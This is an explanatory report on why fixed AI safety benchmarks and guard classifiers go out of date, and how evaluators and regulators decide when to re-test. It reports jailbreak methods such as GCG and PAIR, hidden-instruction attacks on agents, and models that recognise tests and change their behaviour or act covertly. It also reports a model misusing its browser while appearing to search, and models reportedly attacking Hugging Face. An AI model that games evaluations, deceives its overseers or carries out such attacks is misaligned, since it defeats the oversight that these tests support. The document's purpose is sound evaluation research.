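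Other parts of the models contained the information the probes needed. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues paired safe and hazardous scenes with requests to describe the scene or to act on it, and only acting in the hazardous scene counted as harmful. Probes that read the last token of the request, which comes after the image, ranked the harmful combination first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen and 93.0% for SmolVLM2. A probe that used only the image or only the text could do this in at most half of the groups. The failed guards therefore needed different features and new training data.

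In these studies, model updates sometimes worsened ranking, and new data sometimes shifted the best threshold. Shire and Kim measured AUROC at the layer where each probe worked best before the update. At other layers, it fell by as much as 0.106. Duan found a median fall of 0.037 after a common form of fine-tuning and judged many probes stale. Among Fomin's held-out datasets, ranking was poor on BIPIA, and the best thresholds were very different on others.

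Benign examples alone can't distinguish the two failures, because the false-positive rate looks correct in both once the operator resets the threshold. The operator also needs a small number of labelled harmful examples from the new setting. Out of 50 such examples, a guard that detects 35% of harmful inputs would catch about 17, and one that detects 10% would catch about 5.

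## Fixed safety benchmarks for language models and agents

A safety benchmark for a language model involves more steps than a guard classifier, which compares one score with one threshold. Somebody chooses the prompts, runs the model on them, has a judge score the answers and averages the scores. A company then concludes that the model is safe for a particular use. A change of setting can undermine any of these steps even if the benchmark stays the same.

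### From prompts to a safety claim

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the usual jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some studies use as few as 40. If 75 of 150 prompts produce a harmful answer, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The bank in the first section approves its chatbot if it complies with at most 2% of 500 requests, but a result of exactly 2% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 3.7%.

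That interval is also valid only if future requests come from the same source as the test prompts. Most of the datasets contain short, repetitive, single-message requests in English. Beyer and colleagues think this lack of variety helps explain why models still give harmful answers after simple changes to a request, such as translating it or putting it in the past tense.

The results also depend on how the evaluator runs the model. Beyer and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B with GCG, the gradient-guided search behind the 2023 claim of universal attacks, and changed one setting at a time. The attack succeeded 77% of the time with the message formatting that Meta recommends. The rate was 85% with the formatting in a popular software library, 71% with the model's weights stored at lower precision, and 47% without the system message. A bank that rewrites its system prompt could therefore see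 the attack success rate rise or fall sharply on the same requests.

Many evaluators also test at temperature 0, as the Gemma study did. Sampling many answers to each prompt at a higher temperature is more realistic, but it gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 harmless answers to a prompt will be counted as a successful attack.

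A judge's errors also vary with the model and the attack. Beyer and colleagues had two widely used judges score about 5.3 million answers. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. If a company replaces its model and keeps its judge, part of any change in the score may come from the judge making different errors on the new model. The researchers recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence.

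Averaging the scores weights each topic by its share of the test. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) analyses a version of HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests, in which 100 of the 393 requests concern copyright. About a quarter of the score therefore depends on copyright, even for a company whose customers never ask for protected text. An average of harmful answers also leaves out refusals of harmless requests. Of the 44 models in the paper's data, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

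Even a perfect average score describes only the model's answers to the test prompts. To call the model safe for customer service, the bank has to assume that its customers' requests resemble those prompts and that the judge's definition of harm matches the bank's policy.

### Choosing the comparison after seeing the results

Bhatti and Vaddina studied another problem that arises in comparing a system with an alternative. Some companies use a router, a program that reads each request and sends it to one of several models. To test whether routing makes the service safer, an evaluator compares the router with the best single model. LLMRouterBench, a major routing benchmark, picks that model by its results on the test data and then uses the same results as the model's score.

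This favours the single model even when nothing has changed between training and testing. Suppose three models each give harmful answers to 10% of requests. On a test of 100 requests, chance typically moves each score by about 3 points, so the lowest of the three will average about 7.5%. A router with a true rate of 9% is safer than any of the three, but it will usually look worse than the model with the lowest score.

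The bias can be much larger when the test contains new kinds of request. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 5% of past requests and model B to 10%, but on a new category the rates are 20% for A and 8% for B. A router that chooses between them at random has a rate of 14% on the new category. That is 6 points better than A, which a company would have deployed based on past requests, and 6 points worse than B, which an evaluator would pick as the baseline after seeing the test results.

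Bhatti and Vaddina call the difference between the two baselines the selection cost. If $\hat h_i$ is model $i$'s harm rate on the test requests, and $a$ is the model with the lowest harm rate on the training requests, the cost is

$$C = \hat h_a - \min_i \hat h_i$$

It can't be negative, because $a$ is one of the models over which the evaluator takes the minimum.

On HELM Safety, selection added 0.3 to 3.0 harmful answers per 100 requests when the requests were split randomly between training and testing, and 4.5 to 11.3 when whole categories of harm were kept out of the training data. The tests used randomly drawn groups of two, three and five models, as well as all 44 together, and the increase was greater for larger groups. An answer counted as harmful if either of two judges rated it harmful.

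The next table gives the harm rates with held-out categories from a similar run.

| Number of models | 2 | 3 | 5 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, chosen in hindsight | 0.187 | 0.128 | 0.065 | 0.000 |
| Best single model, chosen beforehand | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| Router | 0.223 | 0.181 | 0.139 | 0.082 |

In every comparison, the router does better than the model chosen beforehand but worse than the model chosen in hindsight. When all 44 models are included, each test group has at least one model that happened to give no harmful answers, so even a perfect router could only have tied with the hindsight choice.

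The router's wins are little evidence for routing. In 82% to 91% of the tests with held-out categories, it sent every request to the same model that a company would have chosen beforehand, and the median difference between the two was zero. With random splits, the router beat even the hindsight choice on average. The text of a request predicted harm much better with random splits (AUROC 0.856) than with held-out categories (0.651). Fomin's probes also ranked prompts less well when the training data contained no prompts from the same source.

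### How far the routing result extends

The size of the effect varies greatly between datasets. Bhatti and Vaddina measured the selection cost for pairs of models on seven safety datasets. They had decided beforehand that a dataset would pass only if the 95% interval for the held-out cost minus the random cost lay above zero.

| Dataset | Cost, held-out groups | Cost, random splits | 95% interval for the difference | Test met |
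|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, HarmBench requests | 0.0454 | 0.0026 | 0.0329 to 0.0491 | yes |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.0076 | 0.0036 | 0.0007 to 0.0098 | yes |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.0053 | 0.0002 | 0.0048 to 0.0055 | yes |
| HarmBench, separate release | 0.0019 | 0.0006 | −0.0002 to 0.0023 | no |
| HELM Safety, XSTest requests | 0.0044 | 0.0022 | −0.0013 to 0.0035 | no |
| HELM Safety, SimpleSafetyTests | 0.0064 | 0.0074 | −0.0041 to 0.0047 | no |
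| XSTest, human labels | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | −0.0027 to 0.0008 | no |

HarmBench passed a second test, which compared the held-out cost with the cost after shuffling the category labels, but the researchers added that test later. In the other three datasets that failed, some models had no recorded harm, which leaves little room for a selection cost. The researchers recorded their criteria in their own log, without an independent time stamp.

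Outside the first row, the largest held-out penalty is 0.0076, a sixth of the penalty on HELM's HarmBench requests. The HarmBench figure is also sensitive to the choice of requests and judges. Without the copyright requests, the difference between held-out and random splits falls from 0.041 to 0.011. With all 44 models, the held-out penalty is 0.113 when a flag from either judge counts, but 0.012 with the GPT judge alone.

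The pattern does recur on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), in which attackers hide instructions in the tools' output. The penalty was 0.003 to 0.004 with random splits and 0.027 to 0.028 when Bhatti and Vaddina held out whole groups of tasks. On LLMRouterBench's own data, choosing the best model in hindsight carried no penalty with the full set of 20 models. The researchers had wrongly predicted that the penalty there would be at least five times as high under a shift.

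The direction of the bias is therefore certain, but its size has to be measured for each dataset. The same bias arises when a company tests many models on one benchmark, deploys the safest and cites that model's score. To avoid it, the company can choose the model using one set of requests and report its score on another.

### Who keeps a benchmark up to date

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four in industry and one in academia. They recruited the participants through professional contacts and social media, spoke to each for about an hour by video between November 2025 and January 2026, and analysed the transcripts for recurring themes. The participants' benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity.

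Two participants gave examples of content that had changed. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy, which an older set of prompts wouldn't include. The other, who works on mental health, described trying to catch up with online communities that keep finding new ways around safeguards.

Three participants also expected the definition of harm to change over time and vary from place to place. One thought that people's expectations of a model depend partly on how long their community has used it. The mental-health researcher needed several training sessions and rounds of labelling because clinical psychiatrists disagreed about what counted as harm. Another participant thought a benchmark should record such disagreement, since a stereotype that matters in one country may mean little in another.

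Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark, and he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. He was mainly worried that developers would train new models on the published prompts. The other four hadn't updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. They mentioned the cost, the difficulty of getting new data and the lack of reward for the work. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it.

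The participants in industry said they didn't use published benchmarks for their products. They relied on internal tests, which they revised based on user logs, feedback and attacks by their staff. Interviews with five volunteers from the researchers' own networks can't show how common any of this is, but they give a plausible reason why public benchmarks go out of date even when their developers know that harms change.

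### Fine-tuning after the test

Companies often fine-tune a model, training it further on their own data, after its developer has published safety results. Even harmless data can change how the model responds to harmful requests, and the change may not appear in the language of the original test. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a small Gemma 3 model, fine-tuned on harmless Portuguese data, complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as before. But fine-tuning the same model in languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer harmful prompts in English. A company that repeated only the English test could conclude that fine-tuning had made the model safer.

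Results for medical models are equally mixed. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that a measure of unsafe answers rose from 1.6 to 61.2 in UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 4.8 in another medical version. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), however, found that UltraMedical fine-tuning consistently improved safety. Both results could be right, because the first benchmark tested answers to dangerous medical questions and the second tested control of a robot. In that case, neither result would reliably predict safety in the other use.

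Repeating the old test after fine-tuning can also mislead because the judge may mislabel the new answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources. After training on multiple-choice questions, one model often answered a harmful request with a single letter. The judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, which made a loss of ability look like a loss of safety.

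Models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions rarely gave incoherent answers, but a judge of harmfulness and a judge of refusals still didn't agree on these models. Fine-tuning didn't always leave a model less safe. Harmful answers usually increased after the first one or two passes through the data and then decreased, and the two largest models, with 8 billion parameters, finished at about the level where they started.

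### Attackers who change their methods

Nasr and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should test a defence against attackers who know how it works and adapt to it. A fixed list of attacks can't adapt. In the Gemma study, new attacks on Gemma 4 succeeded at least four times as often as old ones.

A defence trained against a known attack can fail against attacks that work differently. GCG tries to make a model begin its answer with a particular phrase of agreement. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a model trained to withstand GCG. It also resisted other attacks that aimed for the same kind of phrase, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly and doesn't depend heavily on such a phrase. A benchmark made up of attacks like GCG would therefore have overstated R2D2's robustness.

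### Models that recognise a test

A benchmark can also fail because the model responds differently to prompts that look like a test. Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as one or the other. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large developers scored higher than that developer's older ones. The researchers asked the models directly, so the result measures what a model can recognise when prompted, and a model may not consider the question unprompted.

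A mix of public and private tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-5.2 was even easier to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations with users. The signs it cited in its reasoning included obvious ones, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 also mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

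Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning that models write before acting. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing the idea that the situation was a test changed how often the models acted covertly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in counterfactual tests from 2025, reasoning about a test reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement that such a test measures after safety training could therefore come from models recognising the test.

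Newer experiments have found weaker effects. Both of those 2026 papers cite work by Knecht and colleagues, who made similar changes to the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that a model's ability to recognise a test and its tendency to behave differently during one can differ substantially.

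In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it didn't. This comparison isn't enough to show that suspicion made the model safer, because the most obviously dangerous tasks might prompt both suspicion and caution. *SayDo* concluded that recognizing a possible test didn't systematically influence the outcome. In one case, the model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a test, then decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

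Searching a model's reasoning for mentions of a test won't necessarily show whether knowledge of safety tests has affected its score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents about how safety tests work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, although their reasoning never mentioned a test.

### How well fixed prompts predict real use

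Williams and colleagues compared results on a fixed set of real user prompts, which had caused earlier models to misbehave, with how new OpenAI models behaved after release. They also tested an alternative, in which they took a random sample of recent conversations, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. A language model judged these replacements and, after the release, the new model's real answers to users.

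When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the fixed prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 92% for the simulated conversations. One likely reason is that OpenAI had selected the fixed prompts because older models failed on them, so they poorly represent the situations in which a new model fails. The comparison covers only prohibited content, such as sexual material, in one company's models, and the researchers were testing their own method.

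Simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model. The previous model's rates were good predictions because many of them had barely changed. For the types that changed most, simulation was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases.

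The study also shows that old inputs can still be somewhat useful for predicting misbehavior. It repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from these conversations were right 63.9% of the time about which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave more often. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The age of a test set may therefore matter less than whether it was a representative sample of ordinary use when it was collected.

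### The case for keeping a benchmark fixed

An evaluator can compare two versions of a model prompt by prompt if both receive the same prompts. Suppose the old version gives harmful answers to 20 of 500 prompts and the new version to 35, and that 15 of these prompts cause both versions to fail, 5 only the old one and 20 only the new one. If the versions were equally safe, the 25 prompts with different outcomes should divide about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time. If each version received a different set of 500 prompts, the totals would differ by at least this much about 4% of the time. The fixed set therefore gives much stronger evidence from the same number of answers, provided that repeated answers to a prompt don't vary too much.

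The evaluator can also read the 20 new failures and look for what they have in common. A fixed benchmark is useful for detecting regressions, which are faults that an update introduces or brings back, because a fresh sample of prompts might not include the cases that used to work.

Fixed prompts also let other researchers check a result. If every study chooses its own subset of a dataset, researchers have to repeat all the earlier experiments before they can compare new results with old ones. This takes a lot of compute. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG with its usual settings needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for each prompt. A small fixed set keeps the computation manageable and is still large enough to detect big differences. Beyer and colleagues cite one study in which 50 prompts were enough to show that attacks adapted to each model had very high success rates.

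One of the developers Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed said that a public benchmark can hold companies to a standard they didn't set themselves. Williams and colleagues note that a disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million ordinary conversations, so developers still need difficult prompts designed to expose rare and severe failures.

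How much a fixed benchmark can support depends on the claim:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The new version fails more often than the old one on these prompts | The same settings for both versions, and a judge that is accurate for both |
| A known fault is still present | One confirmed failure |
| Fewer than 2% of requests of this kind get a harmful answer | A random sample of such requests, large enough to rule out a rate of 2% |
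| The model is safe for this use | Evidence about the actual users, attackers and configuration, and about how serious the failures would be |

The bank's rule is too lenient to establish the third claim. It allows 10 harmful answers to the 500 requests, but to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, the bank could accept at most 4.

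## Deciding when to repeat a frozen evaluation

After a change, an evaluator has to decide how much of an old test result still applies. Repeating every test after every change would cost too much, and many changes affect only part of the evidence.

### A procedure

The decision takes three steps:

1. Identify what changed: the inputs, the mix of users, the model, the attackers, the definition of harm or the tools around the model.
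2. State which part of the old evidence depended on it. The bank's January result, for example, depended on 500 requests, a judge, a pass mark and one version of the chatbot.
3. Choose the cheapest response that replaces this part. The evaluator can keep the result, reweight it, re-set a threshold, or test again with new data or new attacks.

| What changed | Example | What is out of date | Response |
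|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | The bank redesigns the web page around the chat window | Nothing | Keep the result |
| Mix of users | Spanish speakers go from 10% to 50% of customers but write the same kinds of message as before | The weight of each group in the average | Reweight the old results by language |
| Inputs | Users of a health chatbot start asking about a new weight-loss drug | The range of questions in the test | Collect and label new questions |
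| Model | A supplier updates the model whose activations a guard reads | The guard's threshold, and perhaps its ranking | Re-set the threshold on stored benign prompts, then check detection on labelled harmful ones |
| Attackers | An online community finds a new way round a mental-health safeguard | The list of attacks | Search for new attacks on the current system |
| Definition of harm | The bank's policy now forbids investment advice | The judge's labels | Judge the stored answers again under the new policy |
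| Tools | The bank gives its chatbot access to customers' email | The ways in which an attacker can reach the model, and the damage it can do | Test with instructions hidden in emails |

Before reweighting, the evaluator should label some recent Spanish messages to check that their failure rate hasn't changed. A new policy can take less work than a new model, because the stored answers still come from the current chatbot and only their labels are out of date. The bank needs new requests only if the policy covers subjects missing from the old ones.

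Several changes often happen at the same time. If the supplier updates the model in the same month the bank opens branches in Spain, the bank has to run the test on the new model first. Reweighting the old answers would only show how the old model would have done with the new customers.

The decision is easier if the evaluator recorded, when running the test, what the result depended on. Li and colleagues, who interviewed five benchmark developers, point out that software libraries have version numbers and deprecation notices, but benchmarks have no comparable warning that they are out of date. They want universities and companies to agree on conditions for retiring a benchmark, such as clear evidence that real inputs no longer resemble those in the test.

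### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling new data is often expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled inputs. One of the simplest is average thresholded confidence (ATC). It uses the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to the label it chose.

1. Run the classifier on labelled examples from the old distribution and measure its accuracy. Suppose it gets 8 out of 10 right.
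2. Find a confidence threshold that the same share of these examples exceeds. If the eighth-highest confidence is 0.72 and the ninth is 0.61, a threshold of 0.70 will do.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled new inputs and count how many exceed this threshold. If 6 out of 10 do, the estimated accuracy is 60%.

With $c(x)$ for the confidence on input $x$, and $A$ for the accuracy on $n$ old examples, the threshold $t$ satisfies

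$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[c(x_i) > t\right] = A$$

and the estimate for $m$ new inputs $x'_j$ is

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[c(x'_j) > t\right]$$

The eight old examples above the threshold may not be the same eight that the classifier got right. The method only requires the number of confident mistakes to equal the number of low-confidence correct answers, and the estimate is accurate only if this also holds on the new data. If 3 of the 6 confident answers on the new data are wrong, along with all 4 low-confidence ones, the true accuracy is 30%, half the estimated 60%.

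If only the correct labels change, as they did when the bank adopted its new policy on investment advice, no method that uses only the inputs and the model can detect the change.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ATC with nine other methods, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets that differed from the models' training data. On each dataset, they ranked the models by a method's score and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They called a method effective if the correlation was above 0.7. The table shows results for ATC and for Agreement, which predicts accuracy from how often different models give the same answer.

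| Dataset | Test data | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected like the old ones | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| CivilComments | Online comments with different demographics | 0.81 | 0.82 | 3 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an earlier model misclassified | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
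| Camelyon17 | Tissue samples from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Blond men only | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Women who are ill only | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Across all 29 datasets, ATC was effective on 19 and Agreement on 20. Most methods did well on artificial damage to small photographs, which earlier studies had used most, but much worse on many natural changes. On the hospital data, the models that Agreement rated highest tended to be the least accurate. Consistent with this, Miller and colleagues found that classifiers with equal accuracy at familiar hospitals can differ greatly in accuracy at a new one.

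The methods failed almost completely on small groups that break a pattern in the training data. In CelebA, most blond people are women, so models learn this association and confidently label blond men as not blond. Yu and colleagues checked whether small groups are always a problem by testing five of the methods separately on each of the seven PACS categories. The average correlation there was between 0.64 and 0.79, so they attribute the failures mainly to the misleading pattern.

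The makeup of the test groups may also have contributed. The CelebA group consists entirely of men whose correct label is "blond". One method, confidence optimal transport, compares the predicted labels with the mix of labels in the old data. A perfect model would label all these men blond, which would differ greatly from the old mix. The method's correlation was −0.92 on this group, so it tended to rate better models lower.

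A high correlation doesn't mean the estimated accuracies are correct. A method that rated every model 20 points too high would still rank them perfectly. An operator choosing among several models can use a ranking, but one with a single model and a pass mark needs an accurate estimate, and these correlations don't measure how accurate the estimates are. The benchmark's models are all classifiers, and 27 of its 29 datasets contain images. To use such a method on a chatbot, an operator would have to apply it to a classifier such as the guard.

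### Rare harms and chosen attacks

Even a good estimate of average accuracy can miss a serious failure. The guard from the first section receives 10,000 messages, catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 99 benign ones, so its accuracy is 98.9%. If it later catches only 40 harmful messages, its accuracy is still 98.4%. A label-free estimate would have to be accurate to within half a percentage point to detect this change.

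Attackers also look for inputs that break these methods. GoogLeNet misclassified the altered panda photograph with high confidence, so ATC would probably have counted its answer as correct. ImageNet-A is a milder example because its collectors chose unaltered photographs that a strong model of the time had misclassified. Only one of the ten methods was effective on it.

A small labelled sample is often more useful. Suppose the bank randomly samples 200 of the harmful requests its customers sent in December. If the chatbot still complies with 2% of such requests, the bank should expect about 4 harmful answers, and if the rate has risen to 6%, about 12. If the bank repeats the full test whenever it finds nine or more harmful answers, it would have a false alarm about 2% of the time and detect the rise to 6% about 85% of the time.

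Random sampling doesn't work for very rare failures. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations fail, an evaluator needs about 30,000 random conversations with no failures. For these cases, and for attackers who adapt to a defence, the evaluator has to search for failures directly.

### Detecting a shift

Operators can also test whether recent inputs differ from the old ones at all. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares two samples of any score, such as a guard's. Let $F_0(s)$ be the share of old messages with a score of at most $s$, and $F_1(s)$ the same share for recent messages. The test finds the largest gap between them:

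$$D = \max_s \left|F_1(s) - F_0(s)\right|$$

With $n$ messages in each sample, the test raises an alarm if $D$ is greater than about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. If nothing has changed, this happens 5% of the time, so running the test on fresh samples every day would produce about 18 false alarms a year. An operator can also train a classifier to tell old messages from recent ones. If it does better than guessing on messages not used in training, the two sets differ.

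Neither test measures harm. With 1,000 messages in each sample, the gap has to exceed 6 percentage points to raise an alarm, but only 0.6 with 100,000. If an app update added "Sent from my phone" to every message and slightly shifted the guard's scores, a busy service would detect the shift at once, even if the guard made no more mistakes than before. Shire and Kim's test for any change in a probe's scores had the same weakness.

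A small group of attackers can cause the opposite problem. If 30 of 10,000 recent messages come from people using a new jailbreak, they can change the gap by at most 0.3 points, which is below the alarm threshold of 1.9. The test would rarely detect them, even if all 30 got harmful answers. It would also miss a new definition of harm, because that doesn't change the messages.

### Treating an alarm as the end of a reference

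An operator then needs a rule for responding to an alarm. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, propose that the evaluator should stop relying on the reference, the stored data used as the standard of comparison, and compute a new one, without treating the alarm as evidence of a fault. This is the "refresh" in the title. "Refuse" means giving no score when there are too few data for a comparison, and "decompose" means reporting a separate answer to each question instead of a single pass or fail.

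The researchers tried the protocol in a simulation of a policy that responds to demand and inventory. The policy's own actions determine which situations arise, so an evaluator learns nothing about a component the policy never uses. They fitted the policy at three levels of demand and divided it into 24 components, which gave 72 combinations. A combination needed at least 12 observations in at least 14 of 15 batches to get a score. Only 55 had enough reference data, and 54 of these also had enough current data in the same batches.

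The shift detector's reference came from the middle level of demand. Zhu and Chang then gave the detector 15 fault-free batches from each of the three levels. It raised no alarms at the middle level, 15 at the lowest and 14 at the highest. These 29 alarms correctly detected a change in demand, even though nothing was wrong with the policy. Pooling the results would give a false-alarm rate of 64% (29 of 45), which counts those correct detections as errors.

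A separate part of the simulation shows how faults can go unnoticed. The researchers planted faults that affected a chosen share of the activity in a component, using two methods of placing them. At a share of 15%, the evaluator detected none of the faults in the 54 combinations with either method. At 50%, it detected 37 with one method and 35 with the other, and at 95% it detected all 54 with both. Detection required a clear signal in at least 14 of 15 batches for changes in both directions. This strict rule also helps prevent false detections. The evaluator made none in 20 fault-free components, which is compatible with a true false-detection rate of up to 13.9%.

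The simulation doesn't show that refreshing repairs an outdated reference, because the researchers recomputed the reference from the same stored data and it could not change. They call this "a smoke test, not evidence of adaptation". They warn against copying their thresholds to other systems.

The rule is sensible because a comparison with the wrong reference can mislead in either direction. In a large service, however, ordinary weekly changes could constantly invalidate the reference, so an operator would need to set a minimum shift size as well as a significance level. Zhu and Chang also acknowledge that the components with too little data to score may be the ones that serve small groups of users, whose problems would then stay untested.

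### What the EU code requires

For the most advanced models, regulation also affects when a company must repeat its assessment. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

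Under the English text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". The chapter gives five examples:

- A condition has occurred that the company itself had said would end the justification.
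- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute".
- The model's use, or the way companies build it into other systems, has changed materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations", greatly improve the available tests, or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

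If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new report and a full risk assessment before it releases the change. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report "at least every six months". It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The company must also review its safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

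A change in what users send therefore doesn't necessarily trigger an update to the report. If the model is the same, the first exception removes the six-monthly update, however much the messages have changed. The company must still update the report if it has grounds to believe the change materially undermines its case, but the rule on updates sets no numerical threshold for "materially". A gradual rise in Spanish messages or long documents requires no update if the company doesn't notice it, or notices it and considers it minor. Companies must monitor their models after release, but the chapter gives analysing logs of inputs and outputs as only one example of how to do this.

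The code also applies to the companies that provide these models, not to the systems others build with them. It doesn't require the bank to do anything when the bank rewrites its system prompt or gains a new group of customers.

### What two developers have committed to

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relies partly on a schedule set out in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework. Version 3.0, from February 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report "every 3 to 6 months", according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.2, from April, let a trust that helps oversee the company request external reviews of these reports. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, still includes rules on the timing and external review of Risk Reports.

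OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability that could lead to severe harm. When OpenAI issued this version in April 2025, it planned to publish reports on capabilities and safeguards with each model launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stronger safeguards: OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. The EU code lists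 both an incident and a more capable model as reasons to reassess, and neither depends on a change in what ordinary users send.

OpenAI also has a separate document for its regulatory duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with sections on model reporting and on assessing the framework itself. The company expects to update it as "model capabilities, evaluations, and regulatory requirements develop", a list that doesn't include users or their messages.

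A launch-based rule can miss most of the changes in the first table, since a model released in January may be used differently by December without a new launch. A calendar works better because the evaluation is repeated even if no one has noticed a change. But a regular report provides little information about new inputs unless the company includes tests on recent data. Under either rule, a rise in Spanish messages doesn't prompt an earlier evaluation.

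The EU code offers a way to close this gap by requiring each Model Report to list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its safety justification would stop being valid. For example, a company could write that its justification no longer holds if more than 30% of messages are in languages it hasn't tested, or if a monthly sample of 200 harmful requests produces nine or more harmful answers. If either happened, the company would have to update the report even if the model hadn't changed.
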